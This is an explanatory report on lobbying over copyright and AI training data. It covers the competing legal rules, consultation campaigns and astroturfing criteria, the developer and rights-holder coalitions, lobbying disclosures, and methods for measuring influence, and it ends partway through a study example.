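# AI developers' lobbying over copyright and training data, and how to tell organised influence from public opinion

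## What is in dispute, and what counts as organised influence?

Companies that develop generative AI train their models on billions of texts, images, recordings and other works, many of them protected by copyright. Many developers have asked governments for rules that let them use these works without permission or payment. Rights holders, the people and companies that own the copyrights, have organised to keep or strengthen the requirements to ask and to pay. Both sides lobby, meaning they make organised attempts to influence officials or legislators, whether or not they disclose them. Both also stand to gain if officials believe they have broad public support, so it matters whether ten thousand letters to a ministry express the views of ten thousand people or were sent by one person using a script.

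### Why training involves copying

Training a language model consists mostly of having it predict the next word in existing text. The model's weights start as random numbers. For each word in a passage, software compares the model's prediction with the word the author wrote, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. After enough passages, the weights hold patterns of the language. Copyright protects an author's expression, but it does not cover patterns as such, and it leaves facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to use.

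The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers copy works to train a model. They download the works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and save filtered versions. They copy the finished dataset again onto fast storage, and the training run makes further, temporary copies as the works pass through the model in batches. Copyright reserves copying to the owner, so a developer who makes these copies infringes unless the owner has agreed or the law permits it, though the briefest temporary copies may not last long enough to count. Deleting the files afterwards doesn't change this. Most people who commented on the Office's inquiry accepted, or at least did not contest, that collecting the data involves copying in the legal sense, so the dispute is over whether the law permits that copying without the owner's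 agreement.

Whether the finished model is itself a copy is harder to settle. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks it depends on the model. If a model can closely reproduce a training work without the user supplying the text, the Office reasons, the work must be in the weights in some form. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Munich court found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, while an English court saw no evidence that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained the works at issue. The English ruling was under appeal at the time of the report.

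This matters for lobbying because copyright is territorial: a copy falls under the law of the country where it is made. Large developers told the UK government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. If a trained model contains no copies, its owner can bring it into a country whose rules would have forbidden the training. A strict national rule may then mainly bind smaller firms that train existing models further on specialised data within that country.

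### The possible rules, from most to least permissive

Five kinds of rule are on the table. They differ on whether the owner can refuse and on whether the developer pays.

A broad text and data mining (TDM) exception gives developers the most. It lets anyone copy works for computational analysis, including AI training, without the owner's permission. Singapore's exception is close to this, since it covers commercial use and requires only lawful access, such as through a free page or a subscription. Japan's, which is also often cited as broad, excludes uses meant to let someone enjoy the work's content and uses that unreasonably prejudice the owner. Under a broad exception, rights holders lose both the fee and the power to refuse. The UK government judged this option the greatest risk to their licensing revenue and expected more of them to put their work behind paywalls, which would also hurt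 ordinary readers. Some rights holders also argue that it would break international copyright treaties, which allow exceptions only in special cases that leave the normal market for a work intact and do not unreasonably harm its owner.

The European Union has an exception that applies unless the owner has opted out by stating that a work may not be used (a "rights reservation"). Who gains depends on how many owners would opt out, which nobody knows. If most do, developers will have to negotiate licences, and several large ones opposed the UK's opt-out proposal for that reason. If few do, perhaps because copies of a song or photograph sit on dozens of sites that its maker does not control, the rule works much like the broad exception. Individual creators fear this outcome because they have the least time and legal help for opting out.

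Even the form of a valid opt-out is unsettled. Eleonora Rosati, a law professor at Stockholm University, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that courts in Hungary and the Netherlands had wanted a robots.txt file, a standard file that lists what automated crawlers should leave alone, while courts in Germany and Denmark had accepted a reservation in ordinary language (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

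Fair use is the American approach, and a few other countries have something similar. Courts decide case by case whether an unlicensed use is fair, weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the work
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value

A developer that claims fair use has to prove it. American courts have excused copying by reverse engineers, plagiarism detectors and digital library search, none of which passes the original expression on to readers. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025) that training usually qualifies for the same reason. Rights holders respond with the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. They argue that a language model, unlike a search index, can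 flood the market with substitutes for the works it was trained on.

Fair use is hard to rank by permissiveness because courts have yet to decide how much it allows. OpenAI told the UK government that fair use was a reason it could invest in America. Some British rights holders said they would prefer fair use to the EU's opt-out because they expected judges to interpret fair use narrowly. Both sides can favour the same rule as long as each expects to win in court, but until the courts decide, the rule benefits those who can afford litigation.

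Under compulsory licensing, as under the broad exception, owners cannot refuse the use of their work, but the developer has to pay. A working paper from an Indian government department proposed such a scheme in December 2025, with a public body collecting the money and passing it on to organisations that represent rights holders. Compulsory licensing would help owners too small to negotiate and hurt those whose catalogues are valuable enough to bargain over. The U.S. Copyright Office found little support for it on either side. Record companies expected below-market rates. Technology firms objected to paying for what they regard as already lawful, and the investment firm a16z added that for much of the web nobody could work out whom to pay. Extended collective licensing is a milder version that lets one organisation negotiate for all owners of a given type of work, including non-members, unless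 they opt out.

The strictest rule requires a licence in all cases, which is roughly what the law already requires in much of the world. Rosati told the committee that most countries have no exception covering AI training, so developers should by default be asking for permission. Developers are therefore usually lobbying to change the law, while rights holders usually want to keep it and have it better enforced, and these tasks are not equally difficult.

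One dispute is whether AI developers could license all their training data. Sag calls this a fantasy for the largest language models. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Sag calculates that the *New York Times* would need about 158,500 years to print that many. No single publisher could supply that much text, but many licensors together might supply a good part of it, and the picture agency Getty Images told the Copyright Office that licensed material was already on sale at scale. a16z also objected to the cost, saying that paying individual owners more than a negligible sum would take tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Authors' and publishers' groups replied that companies spending billions on computing can also budget for the works they train on. Licence fees may not reach individual creators, however. The Creators' Rights Alliance,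 which favours licensing, told the UK government that few deals so far had benefited them.

Economic theory doesn't fully support either side. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) reviews two early models. In the first, copyright protection raises overall welfare when a developer uses a small dataset and can find and contract with its owners. For models trained on the whole web, where nobody can negotiate in advance, the effect is ambiguous, and the model points towards allowing the training and letting harmed owners claim compensation afterwards. In the second, generous fair use helps while human-made training data is plentiful but backfires once new work becomes scarce. Both models describe simplified markets, and neither shows which condition holds today.

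Transparency is a separate demand that can accompany any of the five rules. Rights holders want developers to disclose which works they trained on, because an illustrator who does not know that a company copied her drawings cannot sue or ask for payment. Many who backed the strictest option in the UK consultation wanted the existing law plus disclosure, with no new restriction on copying. Technology companies also supported transparency, but in a general form led by industry. Rosati pointed out that disclosure comes only after training, when a company that ignored an opt-out has already used the work. Anyone judging who won a policy fight should assess this demand separately from the exception, because a government can refuse developers the exception and still leave rights holders without disclosure.

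### A consultation is not a vote

Much of the public evidence about this dispute comes from consultations, in which a government invites written views before it decides a policy. The UK's consultation ran for ten weeks from December 2024. Respondents filled in an online survey of multiple-choice and open questions, or sent an email, and officials read each of the 11,520 responses. American agencies follow a similar procedure when they make regulations, publishing a proposal and taking comments. The MIT Communication Lab's guide to public comment on pending regulation explains that they must review and respond to the issues raised before they issue a final rule. Agencies also gather views at an earlier stage through notices of inquiry, which the Copyright Office used for its AI study, and requests for information, which the White House used for its AI Action Plan.

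Anyone may respond to a public consultation, and people often do so at the urging of an organisation that supplies the wording. Officials do not decide by counting responses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard instructions, *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, state that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. The Environmental Protection Agency likewise says it bases its decisions on reasoning and evidence "rather than a majority of votes". There is a statistical reason for this as well as a legal one, since respondents choose themselves, and people whose income is at stake have more reason to write than people who mildly favour cheaper software.

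How much weight the number of comments deserves is disputed. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments Should Be Discouraged* argues that mass comments have no value to an agency's decision and that their number cannot reliably measure public opinion. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take such expressions of public preference more seriously. The point about measurement seems right, but the claim of no value goes too far. Even the NRC's own instructions say that public support or opposition may help guide policy. Mass comments can show that a group exists and cares, but not how large a share of the country agrees with it. In the UK, 81% of respondents preferred licensing in all cases, and many responses repeated or built on templates. A minister can learn something from that figure, but it does not measure public opinion as a poll would.

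### Four questions for sorting campaigns

Nearly all effective politics has an organiser, so "organised", though often used as an accusation, is a poor one on its own. It is more useful to ask whether a campaign has an organiser, who paid for it, whether it disclosed both, and whether the participants are real people who agreed to take part.

Who organised a campaign and who paid for it are separate questions, because the organiser and the payer are often different people. *Serf and Turf* (2011), a study of paid online campaigns, describes a customer who commissions the work, an agent who plans and manages it, and a crowd of workers who carry out the tasks. An investigator may find the agent without ever learning who the customer is.

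| Case | Organiser? | Who paid? | Disclosed? | Participants real and consenting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted response | No | Nobody | Nothing to disclose | Yes |
| Open lobbying | Yes | A company or association | Yes | Yes, and it speaks in its own name |
| Members' letter-writing drive | Yes | Usually the association | Usually | Yes |
| Paid influencer | Yes | A sponsor | Varies | Yes, for a fee |
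| Front group | Yes | A hidden sponsor | No | Often yes |
| Forged comments | Yes | Often unknown | No | No |

Astroturfing is an organised campaign that hides its sponsor or invents its participants so as to look like spontaneous opinion. A bad answer to either of the last two questions is therefore enough to make a campaign astroturfing. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes the harm as the audience losing sight of the "who" and the "why" of a message. Many people seem to have come forward independently, when there may be a single actor with a single purpose.

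Whether the influencer's post counts as astroturfing depends on disclosure. If the post has a clear sponsorship label, viewers can discount it as they would any advertisement. Without the label, the same post is astroturfing, even though the influencer is willing. The same test applies to front groups, and it must apply equally to both sides. A think tank that takes developers' money and lists its donors is not a front group, however closely its papers follow the developers' wishes. A creators' coalition that concealed a record company's funding would be one.

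Forged comments fail the fourth question, and a US case shows why that question has two halves. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission took comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. It received almost 22 million by the official deadline. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) reports that New York's attorney general later traced 9.3 million comments to false identities. Some other submissions carried the details of real people who had given permission without realising it. The article rightly treats duplicate wording, false identity and automation as three separate problems, since people can use software to draft letters they fully agree with, and forgers can type fake ones by hand.

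The answers also come in degrees. An association may publish its membership list and say nothing about which member paid for a particular campaign.

None of the four questions is about whether participants believe what they say. Organised campaigns often involve sincere people, and the clearest documented case is unrelated to copyright. In *Trend Alert*, Jakesch and colleagues (2021) followed WhatsApp groups associated with India's ruling party, the BJP, during the 2019 election. Organisers sent out ready-made tweets and a time to post them, and volunteers posted them. Of 75 such campaigns, 69 put a hashtag on Twitter's nationwide trending list. To outsiders, this looked like the work of paid posters. Yet the researchers had little doubt that at least the occasional participants were genuine supporters, unlike the staff whom Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign paid to post its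 messages. They also declined to call it a grassroots movement, because a political organisation had chosen the wording and timing, so the surge in posts only appeared spontaneous.

A template response to a consultation should be read in the same two ways. One template in the UK exercise argued that an opt-out would most harm small creators, who are the least likely to use it. An illustrator who pastes that in and signs it may be saying exactly what she thinks, in better legal English than she could have written alone. The organiser told her about the consultation and made it easier to respond. Her response is good evidence of her own opinion, but very weak evidence of what illustrators who never received the organiser's email think. Finding that out requires a sample that no campaign has selected.

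## Who lobbies on AI and copyright, and what do public records show?

An association that sends its members a template for a consultation usually also meets officials, submits its own response, buys advertisements and files court briefs. AI developers do all of these things too, sometimes alone and sometimes through shared groups. Public records cover some of this work in detail and some hardly at all.

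### AI Progress and its letter to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that ran the exercise, posted 10,068 replies as *Comments Received in Response to*. One reply, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), is a six-page letter from AI Progress, a coalition that works on copyright. The letter lists eight members: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies are rivals, but all of them benefit if training data stays free.

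Besides a general plea to oppose anything that restricts training data, the letter makes three specific requests:

- affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use
- reject any new statutory licensing scheme for AI training
- prohibit governments from compelling companies to disclose or hand over AI-related intellectual property, including datasets

AI Progress makes much the same argument about fair use as the law professor Matthew Sag. The letter never defines "publicly available". A pirated novel on an open website is publicly available in the ordinary sense, so the request could cover much more than pages that their owners chose to publish.

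The coalition opposes statutory licensing on administrative grounds. Existing schemes may handle millions of works, it says, but one for AI training would have to pay royalties on billions, including works that are anonymous, unclaimed or split among several owners. It also argues that choosing and preparing data takes know-how that companies keep confidential, and that a disclosure law would give this to foreign competitors. That argument is stronger against disclosing methods of preparing data than against disclosing a list of the works used, which is closer to what rights holders want.

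The government published the letter as a file named "Avoq-AI-RFI-2025". Avoq is a Washington lobbying firm, and its *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists the coalition as a client from July 2024, under the name A.I. Progress, Inc. The registration gives Avoq's own office as the client's address and copyright as the only subject. It names two lobbyists, a former Senate committee counsel and a former congressional liaison at the Federal Trade Commission. The file name suggests that Avoq prepared or sent the letter, but it doesn't show who decided what the letter would ask for. In *Copyright counseling for AI innovators*, the law firm Finnegan describes itself as the coalition's legal adviser.

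Avoq also had to name any other organisation that contributed more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helped direct it or took part in it. It named Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The other four members may have joined later, paid less or left others to direct the lobbying.

AI Progress is a 501(c)(4), an American non-profit that can lobby without limit and generally does not have to disclose its donors. It named its members anyway, so it is not a front group, though few people would guess from its name that Google and Meta back it. The letter and the registration do not list how much each member pays.

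### What the companies asked for in their own names

OpenAI and Google also responded to the White House separately. OpenAI wanted a "copyright strategy" that would preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, according to iphonewalle's *OpenAI Calls on U.S. Government to Let It Freely Use Copyrighted Material* (2025). It argued that training is fair use because its models are trained not to replicate works for public consumption. It also asked for relief from state AI bills, counting at least 781, partly because such laws would reduce the quality and amount of training data available to American firms. Google defended fair use and text and data mining exceptions, saying they spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. Both companies also wrote about energy and export controls, while the coalition wrote almost entirely about copyright.

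These requests went further than the same companies had gone in 2023, during the U.S. Copyright Office's inquiry. OpenAI said then that changes to copyright legislation were premature, and Google said the courts were the right place to begin. The Copyright Alliance, an umbrella body for American rights holders, quoted both statements to the White House in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence*. A government can affirm fair use without amending the statute, but the coalition was still asking officials to side with developers in a dispute that Google had wanted judges to take up first. By the Alliance's count, nearly forty federal lawsuits on the question were pending.

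Developers ask for different things in different countries. In the United States they defend existing law, because they expect fair use to cover training. British law has no general fair use doctrine, and Microsoft's *written evidence (AIC0012)* to a House of Lords committee asked for a new exception for commercial text and data mining. Microsoft accepted that copyright owners should be able to opt out of generative AI training, but wanted the opt-out process to follow industry standards rather than fixed legal requirements.

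AI developers' position on disclosure hardly changes from one legislature to another. Microsoft told the House of Lords that companies should describe their crawlers and the general types of data they use, but that a duty to name sources would be impractical. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, told a panel of California legislators in December 2025 not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set. There is a public account of Gray's request because he made it at a hearing, whereas private meetings with legislators rarely leave one.

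### Trade associations and briefs to judges

Much of the American lobbying targets courts. Associations on both sides file amicus briefs, in which someone who isn't a party to a case tries to influence its outcome. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued over Anthropic's use of song lyrics to train its model Claude. Two publishers' associations, a news media association and the Authors Guild supported the music publishers in *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026). The four groups argued that copyright law does not permit systematic copying of human-authored works without permission, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026).

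AI Progress and two technology trade associations, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice, sided with Anthropic that April. AI Progress had listed Anthropic as a member a year earlier. The three groups' *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, A.I. Progress, Inc* (2026) argues that copyright exists to promote progress, that training is a new kind of use, and that the law does not protect authors from competition by new works that copy nothing.

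In August 2026 CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice filed another brief, this time for the defendants in a suit over Mosaic's language models. It has the same headings as the April brief, and whole paragraphs match almost word for word. In April the groups scoffed at the idea that models trained on lyrics will replace songwriters, and in August they made the same point about books and human writers. Illustrators who send a template response to a consultation are doing the same thing. Reusing text is not evidence of bad faith in either case, but the two briefs give a judge only one set of arguments.

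Some of the developers' allies do not sell AI. When Anthropic asked for permission to appeal in the authors' class action *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a trade association coalition supported it in TechNet et al.'s *Brief of TechNet, AI Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025). Two library associations, the digital-rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, and the Authors Alliance also supported it, in Authors Alliance et al.'s *Bartz v. Anthropic Amicus Brief Motion* (2025). Libraries have their own stake in fair use, because American courts relied on it to permit searchable digital copies of their books. The newsletter Disconnect, which is hostile to the developers, attributes anti-copyright activists' support to libertarian politics, which would also be a non-financial motive. Support for a developer is therefore not evidence of funding from it.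 The Authors Guild and the Authors Alliance take opposite sides, so neither can claim to speak for authors in general.

### Chamber of Progress and "Generate and Create"

Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group that calls itself center-left and works on many subjects. In June 2024 it launched "Generate and Create", a campaign to defend training on copyrighted works as fair use. The campaign would highlight artists who use generative AI and show how it lowers barriers to making art, according to Cho's *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use* (2024). When more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement against unlicensed training that October, the group responded the same day, saying in *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) that a licensing regime would seriously harm both. It has since asked the Trump administration to intervene in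 AI copyright lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). In August 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026) filed a joint brief in the Mosaic case.

The group's funders are public. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, listed its corporate partners in autumn 2025 as a16z, Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple and Uber. The list changes, so any claim about who funded the campaign needs a date. Cho counted Meta as a member in 2024, Dayen called it a past partner, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* has since named OpenAI as a partner. Dayen found revenue of $29.9 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023, but those sums covered all of the group's work and predate "Generate and Create",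 so they do not show what the campaign cost.

The group's independence from its funders is harder to judge. It says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Dayen points out that its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, used to lobby for Google, and reports that leaked emails show continuing coordination between the two. The group did not answer his request for comment. The reported coordination makes the absence of a formal veto less reassuring, because a partner that talks to the staff regularly may not need one. It doesn't make Chamber of Progress a front group, since Google is a declared partner.

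Dayen also found that Chamber of Progress's lead outside lobbyist, Steve Elmendorf, worked for Meta and Amazon. Elmendorf signed his firm Avoq's registration for AI Progress, though it names two other people as that client's lobbyists. An official who heard from Meta, Amazon and Chamber of Progress might count three separate voices on copyright without knowing that they shared a lobbyist, or that his firm also represented AI Progress.

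### The rights holders' organisations

The Copyright Alliance says it represents the copyright interests of more than two million creators and 15,000 organisations. Its March 2025 submission to the White House matches that of AI Progress on several points. It asked the administration to leave copyright law alone, let the courts decide on fair use, and oppose opt-out schemes at home and abroad. It also asked the administration to leave licensing to voluntary deals, which rules out a compulsory licence. If the United States never adopts compulsory licensing, both lobbies will have got what they asked for, so we won't be able to tell from that outcome which has more influence.

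The Alliance did argue for one new duty, which was that developers that train on unlicensed works should have to keep records of them and make those records public and searchable where appropriate. So although each side presented itself as the defender of existing law, rights holders wanted a new law to require disclosure and AI Progress wanted one to forbid it.

In July 2025 the Alliance started a public campaign with digital advertisements, events and the slogan "Strong IP Strong AI Strong US". The Copyright Alliance (2025) says its grassroots members had by then sent policymakers more than 6,500 letters about the Action Plan, and it invited others to join in. The organiser was open about its role, which makes this an ordinary letter-writing drive. The Alliance notes that its views may not be those of any particular individual or organisation. NITRD removed duplicate submissions before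 it published the responses to the White House, so the letters may be hard to find in that archive, and a count of templates there may be lower than the number sent.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-industry groups, launched the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign on 22 January 2026. Nearly 800 creators backed it, including Bonnie Raitt, Chaka Khan and members of R.E.M., according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft*. The campaign took out full-page advertisements in major news outlets, called for licensing, and described unlicensed training as theft. British creators campaigned separately against their government's plans.

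The signatories of "Stealing Isn't Innovation" used their own names, and some have an obvious stake in the outcome. Andrea Bartz, for example, is the lead plaintiff in the case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. IPWatchdog didn't report who paid for the advertisements. The partners of the parent group behind "Generate and Create" are known, but the campaign's budget is not. These gaps don't prove that either campaign has a hidden sponsor.

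### What an American lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that lobby the US federal government to file a report every quarter. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, named six lobbyists in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June and reported that they approached the Senate, the House and the White House science office on copyright. The copyright entry includes the TRAIN Act, a bill that would help copyright owners find out whether developers used their works. It also includes piracy in various countries and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from imitation and has little to do with training data. A separate entry on trade lists eight more government bodies, including the U.S. Copyright Office.

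The report does not show which officials the RIAA met, when it met them or what it asked them to change. Filers give one total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and do not split it by subject.

Finding the relevant reports takes care. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists copyright in a single line with AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity, under the code for the computer industry, so a researcher who searched only for the copyright code would miss it. Keyword searches find more reports, but many are irrelevant. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) used terms such as "artificial intelligence", "autonomous vehicles" and "data centers" to count more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That count is a fair measure of interest in AI, but it does not distinguish a lobbyist for a self-driving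 truck company from one for a publisher.

The Act does not cover several of the channels used in this dispute. Court filings and replies to published government requests for comments, such as the AI Progress letter, do not count as lobbying contacts. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying do not have to register as lobbyists, so most chief executives can avoid registering. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia sit on a White House advisory council on AI. That access may be worth more than many paid lobbyists, but spending figures do not include it.

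### Why the totals are not copyright spending

Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that eleven technology companies and their leading associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. The most recent figures are for July to September. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million.

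The latest quarter with comparable figures for rights holders is April to June. Universal Music Group's filing covers online copyright rules, voice imitation and a bill to make radio stations pay performers, according to a summary by the data company Legis1. Sony Music's list includes that bill, the TRAIN Act and piracy (Legis1, 2026). The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy awards, also lobbied on artists' visas and education funding (Legis1, 2026).

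| Organisation | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | Issue One |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | Issue One |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | Issue One |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Issue One |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Issue One |
| Universal Music Group | $660,000 | Legis1 |
| Sony Music | $410,000 | Legis1 |
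| Recording Academy | $120,778 | Legis1 |

The developers in the table outspent the rights holders by nearly sixteen to one, but that ratio depends heavily on which organisations are included. The table omits the RIAA and the Motion Picture Association, which spent $1.9 million and $690,000 respectively in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). If their spending was similar in 2026, adding them lowers the ratio to about five to one.

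Even a complete list would not make the ratio a measure of copyright lobbying. Axios found that Google also lobbied on online advertising, children's privacy, trade and European competition policy. Meta fought over a children's online safety bill in 2026, and Nvidia, which sells chips, is concerned with export rules. Each company's total is an upper limit on what it reported spending on copyright, and the true figure could be a small fraction of it. Music companies probably devote a larger share of their spending to copyright, but a good part of that concerns radio royalties and piracy.

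The sums are less reliable than they look. In the table, spending by Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI totals $4.4 million. POGO says their spending rose 23% in the next quarter to about $7.5 million, which implies roughly $6.1 million for April to June. Double counting may explain the difference, because a company with its own lobbyists includes payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same money as income. The law also lets organisations choose among three accounting methods, two of which use tax definitions that include some lobbying of state governments and the public.

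Avoq's lobbying registration for AI Progress lists copyright as the only issue, so the firm's quarterly reports for that client give a better estimate of spending on copyright lobbying than any member's total lobbying spending does. The reports would still leave out spending on the members' own lobbyists, Finnegan's legal advice and court briefs.

### Brussels and London

The EU and British systems record different things. In the EU, organisations that want to meet senior officials have to join the Transparency Register. Companies report their yearly lobbying costs as a range, how many people do the work and which EU laws they track. As in the United States, the costs are not broken down by subject. But the European Commission also publishes who met its commissioners and senior managers, with the date and topic, and American reports have no equivalent. The register records much less about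 lobbying of national governments, whose ministers vote on EU law.

Britain doesn't require companies that lobby for themselves to report what they spend. Its statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients. Government departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with a few words on the purpose of each. Readers can use these lists to compare how often a minister met Google and a writers' union in the months before a decision, but the lists don't give what either asked for, and they leave out most meetings with the civil servants who draft policy.

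Freedom-of-information requests can fill part of that gap by producing emails, briefing notes and minutes. The person asking has to know roughly what exists, and British departments may refuse if a search would cost too much or if the papers concern policy that is still being made. The policy exemption often keeps documents secret while lobbying could still change the outcome. The US Freedom of Information Act similarly protects internal deliberations, and it does not apply to Congress.

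## How can anyone show that lobbying changed a rule?

Disclosure reports and lists of meetings show that a lobby tried to change a rule. To show that it succeeded, a researcher has to estimate what officials would have decided without the lobbying, which nobody can observe. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews three ways to do this: reconstructing how officials reached a decision, asking people which groups had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. Researchers can also search a finished rule for wording that lobbyists supplied.

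Dür defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. A group can do this by persuading officials, winning over the public or helping to choose who holds office. Sometimes it doesn't need to do anything, because officials favour an industry for fear of losing its investment. Political scientists call this structural power. A minister worried about losing AI companies' investment might relax copyright rules without meeting anyone from those companies.

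### Reconstructing the decision

Process tracing uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps that led to a decision. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, how it approached officials, whom it reached, how they responded and how closely the decision matched the request. She also checks whether something else, such as an election or a court ruling, could explain the decision.

Dür's main example is a 1995 study by Maria Green Cowles, which argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of large companies, helped to get the Single European Act passed. That treaty committed Europe to a single market. The Round Table had access to key decision-makers, its ideas appeared in their decisions, and it was active just as European integration resumed in the mid-1980s. This evidence is consistent with influence, but it would also be consistent with governments already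 wanting a single market and being glad to hear from industrialists who agreed with them.

Gaps in the record are the usual weakness. A researcher who insists on documents for every step will wrongly conclude that lobbying done in private had no effect. Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim credit, officials like to deny that anyone swayed them, and both misremember events.

Researchers don't agree on how much a group must achieve to count as influential, either. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' shipping forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The forum stopped the fund and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted, but the study concluded that it was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential, and he seems right.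 In copyright, whether an opt-out is valid in ordinary language or only in a robots.txt file is a technical question, but it could decide whether thousands of photographers can refuse to let their work be used for training.

### Asking who mattered

Attributed influence is the influence that participants or observers say a group had. To measure it, a researcher asks groups to rate their own influence or one another's, or asks outside experts to rate it. This takes far less work than process tracing, and respondents can take private contacts and structural power into account.

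However, their answers measure reputation, and respondents may have reasons to distort them. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür and a colleague found that campaign groups working on EU trade policy complained that business had great influence and they had little, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the campaign groups. A survey of AI developers and publishers could easily produce the same complaints from both sides.

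Experts have less at stake, but Dür warns that they may repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful, or generalise from a few famous cases. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), however, the groups that American policy historians credited with significant policy changes were often advocacy groups, although business groups are far more numerous. The influence the historians reported also did not grow as the number of lobbyists rose. But these historians write about changes that happened, so they rarely have reason to credit a company that kept a law from being proposed.

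### Measuring the distance between a request and a result

Preference attainment compares what a lobby asked for with what the government decided. The researcher places the lobby's position, the starting policy and the final policy on one scale and calculates:

score = |lobby's position − starting policy| − |lobby's position − final policy|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the distance counts. A positive score means that policy moved closer to what the lobby wanted.

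Suppose a hypothetical country's rules on AI training are scored from 0, where developers need a licence for every work, to 100, where they may train on anything without permission or payment. A developers' association wants 90 and a rights holders' association wants 10. The government publishes a draft rule that scores 40 and, after a year of lobbying, adopts one that scores 60.

- Developers: |90 − 40| − |90 − 60| = 50 − 30 = +20
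- Rights holders: |10 − 40| − |10 − 60| = 30 − 50 = −20

This looks like a victory for the developers' lobbying. But suppose the cabinet had settled on 60 before the association contacted anyone, and published 40 as a cautious first offer. Every number in the calculation stays the same, so the developers still score +20, though their lobbying changed nothing. A measure of influence would need a different starting point:

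influence = |lobby's position − outcome without the lobby| − |lobby's position − final policy|

If the outcome without the lobby would also have been 60, the developers' influence is 30 − 30 = 0. The scale can't show what the outcome would have been without the lobby, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence, such as a cabinet paper that predates the lobbying.

The choice of starting policy also matters. Suppose the existing law stood at 10 and the government adopted a rule at 30. The developers would have lost 10 points compared with the draft at 40, but gained 20 compared with the existing law. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who says that developers won or lost should name the policy they are using for comparison.

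In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) measure how much closer the final rule was to a group's position than the policy that would have applied with no new law. They selected 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and held 95 interviews with European Commission officials, who used a scale from 0 to 100 to place the positions of 1,043 outside participants on 112 disputed issues. On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no tighter limits (0) and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres (100). The official placed the final rule at 75 on this scale. With no new law, the policy would have stayed at 0, so the manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

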